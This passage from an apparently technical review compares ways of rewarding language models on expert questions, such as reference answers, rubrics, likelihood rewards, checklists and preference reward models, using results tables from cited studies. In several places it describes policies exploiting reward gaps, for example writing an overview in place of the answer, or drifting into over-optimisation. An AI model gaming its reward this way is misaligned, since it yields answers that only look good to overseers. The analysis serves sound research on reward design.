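| | No rubric | Per-question rubric |
|---|---|---|
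| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row's reference-scoring cell, the judge reads the reference answer. In the other cell, which scored 35.9%, the generator read the reference answer while writing the rubric, and the judge saw only the rubric. The experiment doesn't include a judge that sees both the rubric and the reference answer.

Compared with direct scoring, the reference answer alone added 7.8 points and the rubric alone added 8.1. If these gains had added up in full, the policy trained with both would have scored 39.8%. It scored 35.9%, which suggests that the two aids give the judge much of the same help. The rubric added only 4.2 points when the judge already had the reference answer, and the reference answer added only 3.9 when the judge already had the rubric, about half of what each added alone.

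Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" reference scoring, but the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%. That 0.3-point difference is too small to be meaningful when two nearly identical set-ups in the same paper differ by 1.3 points. The researchers also had six models write rubrics without the expert's answers, and the policy trained on Qwen-32B's rubrics scored 31.1%, slightly below reference scoring. These results suggest that a rubric written without the expert's answer is about as useful as the answer itself. The 4.2-point lead for rubrics written with the expert's answer is more credible, although it also rests on one training run per method.

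The generator's knowledge probably explains only a small part of these gains. The smallest generator, Qwen-7B, almost certainly knew less medicine than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, but its rubrics still produced a policy that scored 31.9%, 8 points above direct scoring.

The judge's instructions suggest another explanation. In direct scoring, reference scoring and implicit rubric scoring, the judge must begin its reply with the rating, so it cannot first write down what a good answer would contain. A rubric provides that analysis, even when a weaker model wrote it. If this is the main reason that rubrics help, a judge that reasons before it rates could get much of the benefit without one.

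A policy trained with physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% reached with model-written rubrics. A policy trained to imitate expert answers, without any reward, scored 20.4%, the lowest in the comparison. Imitation teaches a policy the expert's omissions along with the facts, while training with rewards allows it to write a fuller answer than the expert's.

### Four rewards on questions drawn from documents

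A larger test in 2026 gave a different result for medicine. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, generated questions, reference answers and rubrics together from ordinary web pages and PDFs, the kind of text used in a language model's first training stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered out documents that were vague, promotional or had too little information to support a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the rest with a subject and up to three kinds of reader, so one medical article might lead to a question from a clinician and another from a family caregiver.

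Gemini then reads the document and writes the question, the reference answer and the rubric in a single pass. The question has to make sense without the document. Claude checks that the answer is faithful to the source, that the question doesn't give the answer away, and that the rubric is usable. It also rejects answers that are very short or only say yes or no. It would probably reject a reference answer as brief as the sentence on boric acid.

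The pipeline produced 101,847 questions, about 14,000 of them on medicine and health. The rubrics average nearly 11 criteria, about three of which have negative weights. The generator writes more criteria for more complex questions, up to 15.

No expert is directly involved, and the quality of a reference answer depends on the document behind it. One example concerns HSV-1, the virus that causes most cold sores. A response gains 10 points for identifying the virus and loses 10 for leaving out the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. Under GRPO, a penalty for leaving something out works like an equal bonus for including it, so the policy is rewarded as much for distinguishing the amino acids as for making the diagnosis. A clinician might not have weighted them equally, and the equal weights probably come from the document's emphasis.

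Li, Bao and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on these questions with four different rewards. The larger Qwen3-32B was the judge. The per-question rubrics used explicit aggregation. The seven tests cover health, writing, following instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval+ and MBPP+). The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores.

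| Test | Direct scoring | Generic rubric | Reference scoring | Per-question rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 44.43 | 45.97 | 50.13 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | 38.84 | 39.19 | 37.12 | 38.24 |
| IFEval | 34.20 | 45.66 | 10.54 | 54.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.01 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K | 85.97 | 86.05 | 85.67 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 33.54 | 34.76 | 29.88 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ | 62.16 | 61.90 | 61.40 | 63.16 |
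| Average of all seven | 49.53 | 51.79 | 46.25 | 52.69 |
| Average without IFEval | 52.08 | 52.81 | 52.20 | 52.32 |

Li, Bao and colleagues emphasise the average score, on which per-question rubrics come first and reference scoring last. That ranking depends almost entirely on IFEval. Without IFEval, the four averages are within 0.8 points of one another, and the generic rubric leads. Per-question rubrics also come first or tie for first on five of the seven tests, but on four of those five, their lead over the generic rubric and reference scoring is within the published margins of error.

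On HealthBench, reference scoring beat per-question rubrics by 8.7 points (95% intervals of 48.9 to 51.4 and 40.3 to 42.6). Even direct scoring, where the judge sees neither a reference answer nor a rubric, beat the per-question rubrics by 3 points. The intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, but the 8.7-point gap is too large to be explained by the variation seen between similar runs elsewhere.

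IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Every other training method in the paper scored at least 28 on it, so reference scoring's 10.5 means that it harmed the model's ability to follow such instructions. Li, Bao and colleagues explain that following instructions depends on satisfying explicit constraints, which a comparison with one answer doesn't capture. The policy may have learned to write in the style of the reference answers regardless of what the user asked for.

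How the judge made the comparison could matter. The paper describes its reference reward as a "similarity-based score", whereas the judge of Gunjal and colleagues rated overall quality, with the reference answer as a benchmark. A response can be better than the reference answer without resembling it, and a similarity score would mark it down for the difference. The IFEval result is therefore a reason to be wary of rewarding resemblance, and reference scoring with a better prompt might avoid the problem.

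In the same paper, a policy trained to imitate the reference answers scored 35.78 on HealthBench, more than 14 points below the policy rewarded for similarity to those answers. Gunjal and colleagues also found that using reference answers to score responses worked much better than training the model to imitate them.

### Why the two studies disagree on medicine

In one HealthBench experiment, rubrics written with the reference answer did 4.2 points better than comparing responses with that answer, but in the other they did 8.7 points worse. The two studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for the opposite results is partly a guess.

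The most likely reason is that the training and test questions were similar. In the two-by-two experiment, the policy was trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on others. A criterion such as "advises the user to seek emergency care" would come up often in both sets. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing amplifies the gains from rubrics. When they trained on other medical questions, rubrics beat reference scoring by only a small margin. In *ARES*, where only about one question in seven concerned health and all the questions came from documents, rubrics did worse than reference scoring. Training with per-question criteria seems to teach a model to do what the criteria list, which helps most on questions that call for the same things.

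The judges also differ: Qwen3-32B is probably better than GPT-4o-mini at using a long reference answer, and rubrics help weak judges most. The kind of aggregation may matter too. Explicit aggregation gives no credit for anything the rubric leaves out, while a judge that gives one overall rating can still reward a useful remark that no criterion mentions. HealthBench's physicians often ask for general good practice, such as finding out more about the patient, and a rubric built around the facts in a web page might have no criterion for it.

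### Rewards that need no judge

A reference answer can produce a reward without any judge if the trainer asks how likely the policy itself was to write it. The method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call VeriFree works in this way:

1. The policy reads the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The trainer puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go.
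3. The policy computes the probability it would have given to each token of the reference answer.
4. The product of those probabilities is the reward for the reasoning.

If x is the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer, the reward is π(y* | x, z), the probability that the policy π writes y* after x and z. Zhou and colleagues show that this equals the average verifiable reward when only one answer counts as correct:

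$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The indicator is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so only the correct answer's term remains in the sum. Suppose some reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time. An ordinary check would return 1 for about three samples in ten and 0 for the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, which gives the same average with less noise. It also trains the policy to write the reference answer, with more weight when the reasoning already makes that answer likely.

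Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a small model trained to check whether an answer matches the reference. On MMLU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checking model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree therefore does about as well without having to run a checking model.

Multiplying the token probabilities is the weak point, because the product shrinks rapidly as answers get longer. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a seven-token answer has a probability of 0.48, but a 150-token answer has a probability of about one in seven million. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, a limit that would exclude even the sentence on boric acid.

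To handle longer answers, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average. In their example, two sets of token probabilities, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), differ only in the first token, perhaps because the policy preferred a synonym. Their products differ by a factor of five, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.55. The method also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the policy earns nothing for an answer that was already easy to predict:

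$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} p_t^{\text{with reasoning}} - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} p_t^{\text{without}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Here p is the probability of each token in the reference answer, |y*| is the number of tokens, and the clip keeps the reward between 0 and 1. On TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, the policy scored 55.4% with this reward and 33.5% when Yu, Ji and colleagues replaced the average with the likelihood of the whole answer. Across seven tests, the policy trained with the average averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.0% for a policy trained with a checking model and 49.4% for VeriFree. All seven tests have definite answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the reward would work on open medical or legal questions.

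The evidence is discouraging for long answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this family of rewards on mathematical proofs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned almost nothing when rewarded with the plain probability, as the average log-probability it gave to each reference proof only moved from −1.287 to −1.286 (higher is better). Rewarding the logarithm of the probability raised it to −1.112, the same as ordinary imitation without reasoning. The model's reasoning also shrank rapidly under the logarithmic reward, so the training had in effect turned into imitation. That is a bad sign for expert questions, because imitation produced the lowest HealthBench score in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

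Both VeriFree and the averaging method remove the policy's own answer before computing the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on the answer a user would read. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) keeps the policy's answer and measures how likely the policy is to produce the reference answer after giving its own. This allows partial credit. When the reference answer is 14, a response of 14 earns 0.752 and a response of 13 earns 0.313. Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on the question, and a probability can't reflect that. For the bicarbonate question, an answer that repeats most of the expert's explanation but changes 150 mEq to 780 mEq might be scored as very close to the reference.

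### Saying more and getting it right

Reference answers and rubrics also create different incentives. Comparing a response with a reference answer can catch statements that the reference contradicts. A rubric mostly rewards a response for what it includes, and doesn't penalize an error that no criterion names. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training a policy on one incentive or the other.

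The study kept the starting policy, questions and judges fixed and changed only the reward. Half of the 4,000 training questions came with a document to answer from, and the rest were open questions from real chatbot users. The grounding reward is 1 if the document, or general knowledge where there is no document, supports every factual sentence in the response, and 0 otherwise. The study didn't include reference scoring. The grounding reward is stricter, but it isolates the part of reference scoring that guards against false claims.

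The rubric reward measures how fully a response covers a list of points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of required and optional points for a question, and a third model merges the two lists. If a response covers some but not all of the required points, its reward is 0.8 times the share it covers. Optional points count only once a response covers every required point, and can then raise the reward from 0.8 to 1. For example, a response that covers four of five required points earns 0.64, however many optional points it includes.

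A mixed reward gives half its weight to grounding, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to whether a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained policy. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Responses with every claim supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per response | Creative writing, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
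| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

With the grounding reward, the policy learned to write shorter responses. In early runs with a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, responses became so short that the researchers added a penalty for answers too short to assess. With the rubric reward, the policy's number of claims more than doubled, and the share of responses with every claim supported fell by more than half.

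The rubric-trained policy was probably more accurate than the fall suggests, because a response with 36 claims has more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test than one with 16. If errors were independent, the untrained policy's figures would imply that about 91% of its claims were supported. At that rate, only 3% of responses with 36 claims would pass, but 9.7% did, which implies a rate of about 94%. So the individual claims may have become slightly more reliable. Each response would still contain more unsupported claims, about 2.3 on average compared with 1.5, and in a medical answer one may be enough to do harm.

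Every figure in the table was higher with the mixed reward than for the untrained policy. With the second model, the mixed reward also raised grounding, coverage and the creative-writing win rate, although claims per response fell from 19.4 to 17.8. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that rubrics work best as a complement to grounding. By the same reasoning, it may help to give the judge both a rubric for checking coverage and a reference answer for finding contradictions.

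### How much does the test favour rubrics?

Most of the evidence for rubrics over reference scoring comes from HealthBench, which itself grades responses with checklists. This favors policies trained on checklists, because they have practiced for that kind of grading. The overlap between the training and test judges in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments matters less here, because every policy in the comparison was trained with the same judge, and its general biases should have helped them all.

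Two results suggest that this advantage is limited. The physicians' rubrics most closely matched the test's criteria in form and authorship, but gave no measurable benefit over model-written ones. In *ARES*, per-question rubrics produced the worst of the four HealthBench scores, so training with checklists doesn't guarantee a high score on a test that uses them. The bias could still explain a lead as small as the one over reference scoring. A blind comparison of the two policies' responses by specialists would provide better evidence than another benchmark score.

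### Which questions suit which method

Questions with one short correct answer don't need a rubric or a judge to compare the response with the expert's answer. An automatic check works when the wording is predictable, and a probability reward can replace that check when the wording varies a little.

Reference scoring should do well when the expert's answer is complete and the judge is capable. The bicarbonate answer, for example, gives the formula, the safe dose and the reason for caution. A judge can detect that 780 mEq in four hours contradicts this answer and treat the contradiction as decisive, without anyone choosing the right weights. It can also detect errors that a rubric's writer failed to anticipate. Reference scoring needs only one judge call per response, and nobody has to write a rubric.

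A rubric has an advantage when the reference answer contains little detail. From the boric acid sentence, a judge can learn which solvent is correct, but not how to rank two responses that both choose ethanol. A rubric generator trained on some chemistry can add criteria on polarity, but the reward then depends more on what the generator added than on what the expert wrote. Rubrics also help when a question has several explicit requirements, which a judge comparing two texts might overlook, and when the judge is weak or has to rate a response without reasoning first.

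It is harder to say which method suits the question about the tenant. A good response might use a different legal argument from the reference answer, and a judge comparing the two would mark it down. A rubric can avoid this if its criteria describe what any sound answer must do, such as establishing whether the tenant gave notice. But if the generator only turns the expert's argument into a list, the response will score just as badly, and a judge limited to the listed criteria can't make an exception for it.

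## Is a checklist better than a reward model trained on preferences?

Gunjal and colleagues never trained a policy with a preference reward model, so *Rubrics as Rewards* can't settle this question. Two other studies trained policies with each kind of reward, though neither drew its rubrics from expert answers. In one, which reward worked better depended on the test. In the other, it depended on how much work went into the rubrics.

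### Checklists against ready-made reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. They had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then read the responses, wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. A model can also turn an instruction directly into yes-or-no questions, but these may just repeat the instruction. When the researchers compared the two kinds of checklist for 50 instructions, they preferred the one based on responses in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%.

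Every checklist also includes one universal item with the maximum weight, which checks whether the response addresses the request directly, without padding and in a suitable tone. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because some early policies had learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

The 72-billion-parameter model also acts as the judge. It scores each item from 0 to 100, and the trainer averages 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checking whether, for example, a text contains the letter R at least three times, so the model also writes a small program for such items. The program returns 0 or 100, and the trainer averages this with the judge's score. The response's final score is the weighted average over all items.

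The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. The trainer keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and labels the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Unlike GRPO, DPO here uses a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score new responses as the policy changes.

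For comparison, two public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), labelled pairs in the same way. In another run, the 72-billion-parameter judge gave overall scores without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, lenient | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
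| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates the results. Checklists won on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which measure whether a response follows explicit instructions. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use general requests and report win rates against GPT-4, Skywork won every comparison. ArmoRM also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. The paper's narrower claim that only the checklist improved the policy on every benchmark is correct, although the gain on strict IFEval was 0.1 points.

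Length bias explains only part of Skywork's advantage. Its lead over the checklist on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 when scores are adjusted for length. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for style increases its lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. So training with Skywork seems to have improved something in the policy's responses that people (or the models used as judges in their place) like and the checklists didn't cover.

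The checklist's judge was much larger than either reward model, but size alone doesn't explain the better results, because using the same judge without a checklist lowered the FollowBench score. Checklist quality also mattered. With checklists written from the instruction alone, the policy met all the constraints on FollowBench 72.8% of the time, which is lower than the 75.3% with the better checklists but higher than with either reward model.

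Skywork was also better than checklist scores at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, a test of reward models. It scored 98.1% on reasoning and 93.0% on safety, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for checklist scores. A reward model can be better at recognising good answers and still train a policy that follows instructions less well. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that their method is no substitute for safety training.

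These checklists contain little of what an expert would add. One instruction is about how dyspraxia, a disorder of physical coordination, affects a fire officer's command of an incident. Its checklist covers whether the response explains the effects, includes several of them, flows logically, stays relevant and is concise. It contains no facts about dyspraxia, so a fluent but false response could pass unless the judge knew better. The study is good evidence that checklists help with explicit requirements, but weak evidence about whether they improve medical or scientific accuracy.

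### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward needs to be accurate mainly at the top of its range. Their argument starts from the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it optimised perfectly while paying a penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

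Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward for response y to question x, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, training increases the probability of a response with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0 by a factor of 148. The trained policy therefore rarely produces the responses that the reward ranks near the bottom, so errors in their order matter little.

To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward is spread the same way but may put responses in the wrong order. If g(u) is the true quality of the responses that receive reward u, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is an average of g(u), with weights w(u) that grow with the reward:

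$$W = \int_0^1 g(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

The table applies this formula to a perfect reward and two faulty ones. The first faulty reward ranks the worse half of responses in reverse order, and the second does the same to the better half. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Perfect reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
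|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

Reversing the worse half causes a drop of at most two points. Reversing the better half does little harm at first, but as optimisation gets stronger, the win rate rises to 63% and then falls to 55% through over-optimisation, even though the reward keeps rising.

The argument applies to any reward, including one from a preference model, so it doesn't by itself favour rubrics. It also assumes the reward depends only on a response's true quality. A reward with a length bias breaks that assumption, because it gives different scores to two equally good responses of different lengths.

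### Criteria that separate excellent from good

To make rubrics more accurate at the top, Zhang and colleagues start from a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the question alone. They score a pool of responses from strong models, take the two with the highest marks, and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. It then adds, splits or rewrites criteria accordingly, and the process repeats with the new top two. (The last step of *RubricHub*, which makes criteria harder, works in a similar way.)

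In their medical example, a girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose a clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for mentioning other nerves the clot may affect. With these criteria, the first response scores 25 out of 27 and the second scores 22.

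A criterion for urgent imaging is sensible. But the second response explained how the infection could have spread from the tear duct, and a criterion for that explanation might have favoured that response instead. The procedure finds differences between good answers, then relies on GPT-4.1 to judge which ones matter. An expert's answer could help with that choice, but the method doesn't use one.

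The refinement made rubrics agree more often with GPT-4.1's preferences between strong responses, but even the refined rubrics failed to pick its preferred response in about half of the pairs. Agreement rose from 40.3% to 49.2% after four rounds with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 47.9% when the pairs came from a wider set of models. These figures count ties as mistakes, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than chance.

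### A preference model trained on health questions

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare these rubrics with a preference reward model on medical questions. This comparison is more relevant to expert questions than the DPO study, because they used both rewards to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO. To build the preference reward model, they had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two responses to each of 5,000 questions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict those choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. In separate runs, the response pairs came from the untrained policy, the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both.

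The win rates below compare each trained policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Reward in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, pairs from the policy | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Preference model, pairs from Gemini | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Preference model, both kinds of pairs | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
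| Rubric refined on one Gemini pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric refined on four Gemini pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

A preference model trained on a modest amount of data beat the plain rubric on win rate and roughly tied with it on HealthBench. The best rubrics beat the best preference model by about 4 points on win rate and 5 on HealthBench. The small gaps are weak evidence because each method has only one score and no error bars, but the steady improvement from more refinement is more convincing.

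Adding Gemini's responses to the preference model's data raised the win rate by 3.9 points but did not improve the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned superficial features that raise a judge's ratings. Strong examples were more useful for rubrics, perhaps because a written criterion can include the medical point without the style.

The preference model had some disadvantages, though. It learned from Gemini and the weak starting policy, while the best rubrics drew on 16 strong models. It also scored medical answers with 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1-mini graded answers against the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained successful preference models on far more data, up to 20 million samples. The experiment shows that rubrics can work better than a preference model with a few thousand questions, but not which method would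 work better with plenty of expert comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies for longer on health and finance questions. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair of responses, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined on varied strong responses, the decline came much later. Better rubrics therefore delayed over-optimisation, but the long runs didn't include a preference model, so they don't show whether rubrics delay it longer than preference models do.

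### Learning the checklist from preferences

Preference data can also teach a model to write rubrics. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) starts from pairs in which one response has already been marked as better. A large Qwen model assesses each response on the dimensions relevant to the question, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passages that support its assessment. It then writes a short rubric that explains why one response won. A filter discards the rubric unless a judge using it picks the same winner.

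About 3,000 of these examples are enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write such rubrics. The model writes each rubric after seeing the two responses, and a judge then uses the rubric to choose between them.

In one test case, the user wants an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a short, complete paragraph, and the other is long, full of headings, and breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chooses the longer response, citing its detail. With the generated rubric, which requires a complete summary and forbids unrequested headings, it chooses the short one. The first rule correctly penalizes the unfinished response, but the second is doubtful, since many good executive summaries have headings.

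Liu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for reward models. The table compares it with INF-ORM, the best ordinary preference reward model they compared, and BR-RM, which reasons in text before choosing but doesn't use rubrics in this way. The RM-Bench Hard column is the most relevant to length and style biases.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | Average of three benchmarks |
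|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 44.8 | 81.4 |
| BR-RM, 8 billion | 91.0 | 76.1 | 85.2 |
| CDRRM, 8 billion | 92.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| CDRRM, 14 billion | 92.8 | 83.4 | 88.3 |

The preference model is still the best on RewardBench, but on the hard pairs it does worse than random guessing. None of the five ordinary reward models in the comparison scored above 54.3 on those pairs, which is strong evidence that style can mislead such models. But BR-RM avoids most of the problem just by reasoning first, so the rubric accounts for only the last 5 to 7 points.

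Accuracy also depends on how good the rubrics are. With the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge and no further training, average accuracy was 76.4% without rubrics, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. The one-step rubrics added only 0.3 points on RM-Bench overall. Many criteria in existing rubrics also seem to be redundant. When Liu and colleagues randomly removed one to three criteria from the training data of an earlier method, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

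Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these judges, and the DPO study showed that accuracy on RewardBench poorly predicts how well a trained policy performs. CDRRM also compares two responses rather than scoring each one alone, so comparing all the pairs in a GRPO group of 16 would take 120 judgements per question.

### Ranking responses at a lower cost

*RankBuffer* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to get comparisons. For each question, the trainer stores a few earlier responses in order from worst to best. The judge reads a new response, along with the question's rubric, and places it somewhere in that order. If several new responses land in the same gap, the judge ranks them against one another. The reward depends only on the final order:

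$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{G-1}$$

where G is the number of responses in the group and q is a response's position, counting from 0 for the worst. With eight responses, rewards run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.29. (A small bonus for correct formatting comes on top.) As the policy improves, the trainer adds some of its responses to the stored set and removes stored ones that no longer help to separate new responses.

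In RankBuffer, a DeepSeek model reads seven stored answers to a question, ranked by quality, and then writes a rubric with three to five weighted criteria. RankBuffer therefore combines rubrics with comparisons, and the stored answers work like several reference answers of different quality.

The experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Each score is the average of four tests of general requests and writing.

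| Reward | Average score | Judge tokens | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rubric score, ordinary GRPO | 53.1 | 25 million | 31,000 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 89 million | 37,000 |
| Every pair compared (RRC-SCR) | 57.7 | 201 million | 104,000 |

RankBuffer came within half a point of the full comparison with less than half the tokens. It still used three and a half times as many tokens as scoring each response once. Most of its gain over ordinary scoring came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 72.7 to 82.8. The gains on the other three tests were between 1.9 and 2.7 points.

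The same model judged the responses in training and in all four tests, so the policy may partly have learned what that model scores highly. The comparison also didn't include a reward model trained on preferences. Another drawback of ranking is that it orders responses even when they are equally good, and GRPO then trains the policy on that order. A checklist can give them all the same score, in which case GRPO doesn't update the policy.

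### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Data needed | Judging cost per response | New question | Readable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from an expert answer | One expert answer per question | One judge call, or one per criterion | Needs a new rubric, and usually a new expert answer | Yes |
| Preference reward model | Thousands to millions of comparisons | One pass through the reward model | Works immediately | No |
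| Rubrics learned from preferences (CDRRM) | About 3,000 comparisons, plus a strong model to explain them | Writing a rubric and judging, for each pair | Needs two responses | Yes |
| Ranking with a rubric (RankBuffer) | A rubric, and stored responses in order | Slightly more than one judge call, with a longer prompt | Needs a rubric and stored responses | Only the rubric |

An expert can usually choose between two answers faster than write one. But a comparison records only which answer the expert preferred, while a written answer shows what a correct response contains. A rubric made from the written answer can then be used to grade every response the policy writes to that question. For a narrow specialty with a few thousand questions and few available experts, writing answers is probably a better use of the experts' time. A preference model has the advantage for a general chatbot, which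 constantly gets new questions that no expert has answered.

Checklists take the most compute when the judge scores every item several times. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight high-end GPUs to score their response pairs, compared with three hours to train the policy. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. A preference model reads each response once and outputs a score without generating text, so a small one adds little compute to training.

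If a preference model gives the 780 mEq overdose a high score, a developer can examine only the score, and the usual remedy is to collect more comparisons and retrain. A rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, so a doctor can see which criteria earned points and change their weights. Rubrics have their own bias, since most criteria reward a response for including something, which can also make responses longer.

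### Qualities that people don't write down

People often know which of two answers is better before they can explain why. For example, a good reply to a frightened patient might give the one fact that matters and leave out others that are true but alarming. A doctor would probably prefer that reply to a complete list of risks, but might never think to write a criterion that rewards leaving out alarming facts. A preference model can still learn from that choice if enough of its training pairs show the same judgement.

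The checklist studies show signs of this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues had to add their universal item because checklists had left out something as basic as answering the question directly. They discovered the gap only after policies had started to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues excluded creative writing from their hand-picked general question set, along with any request that has no objectively better response, such as one for a good bedtime story. Preferences would probably be most useful for those requests, so results on that set provide little evidence about them.

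Rubrics can include some of these qualities once somebody notices them. CDRRM is an attempt to automate this by prompting a model to explain why people preferred one answer. But the explanation is only a guess, and CDRRM's filter accepts any explanation that predicts the preferred answer. A preference model doesn't need an explanation, so it will learn a bad reason as readily as a good one. If doctors chose the better-formatted answer because they were in a hurry, the preference model would learn to reward formatting.

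Reward models trained on preferences have not yet been tested fairly on expert questions. In the health experiment, GPT-4.1 chose between responses, so the reward model could only learn to predict GPT-4.1's choices. A fairer test would pay two groups of physicians for the same number of hours, one to write reference answers for rubrics and the other to compare responses. Other physicians could then judge responses from the two resulting policies without knowing which policy produced which.

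## Does the method carry over to law and research planning?

Court judgments and research papers contain many expert answers, although nobody wrote them as replies to a question. They are many pages long, so a rubric writer has far more to draw on than the one sentence about boric acid. But they are imperfect answer keys, because another court might have decided the case differently, and another research team might have reached the same goal by a different method.

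### A judgment as a tree of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 Korean district court judgments in civil and administrative cases. The policy receives the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claim, and has to predict the court's order and explain the reasoning.

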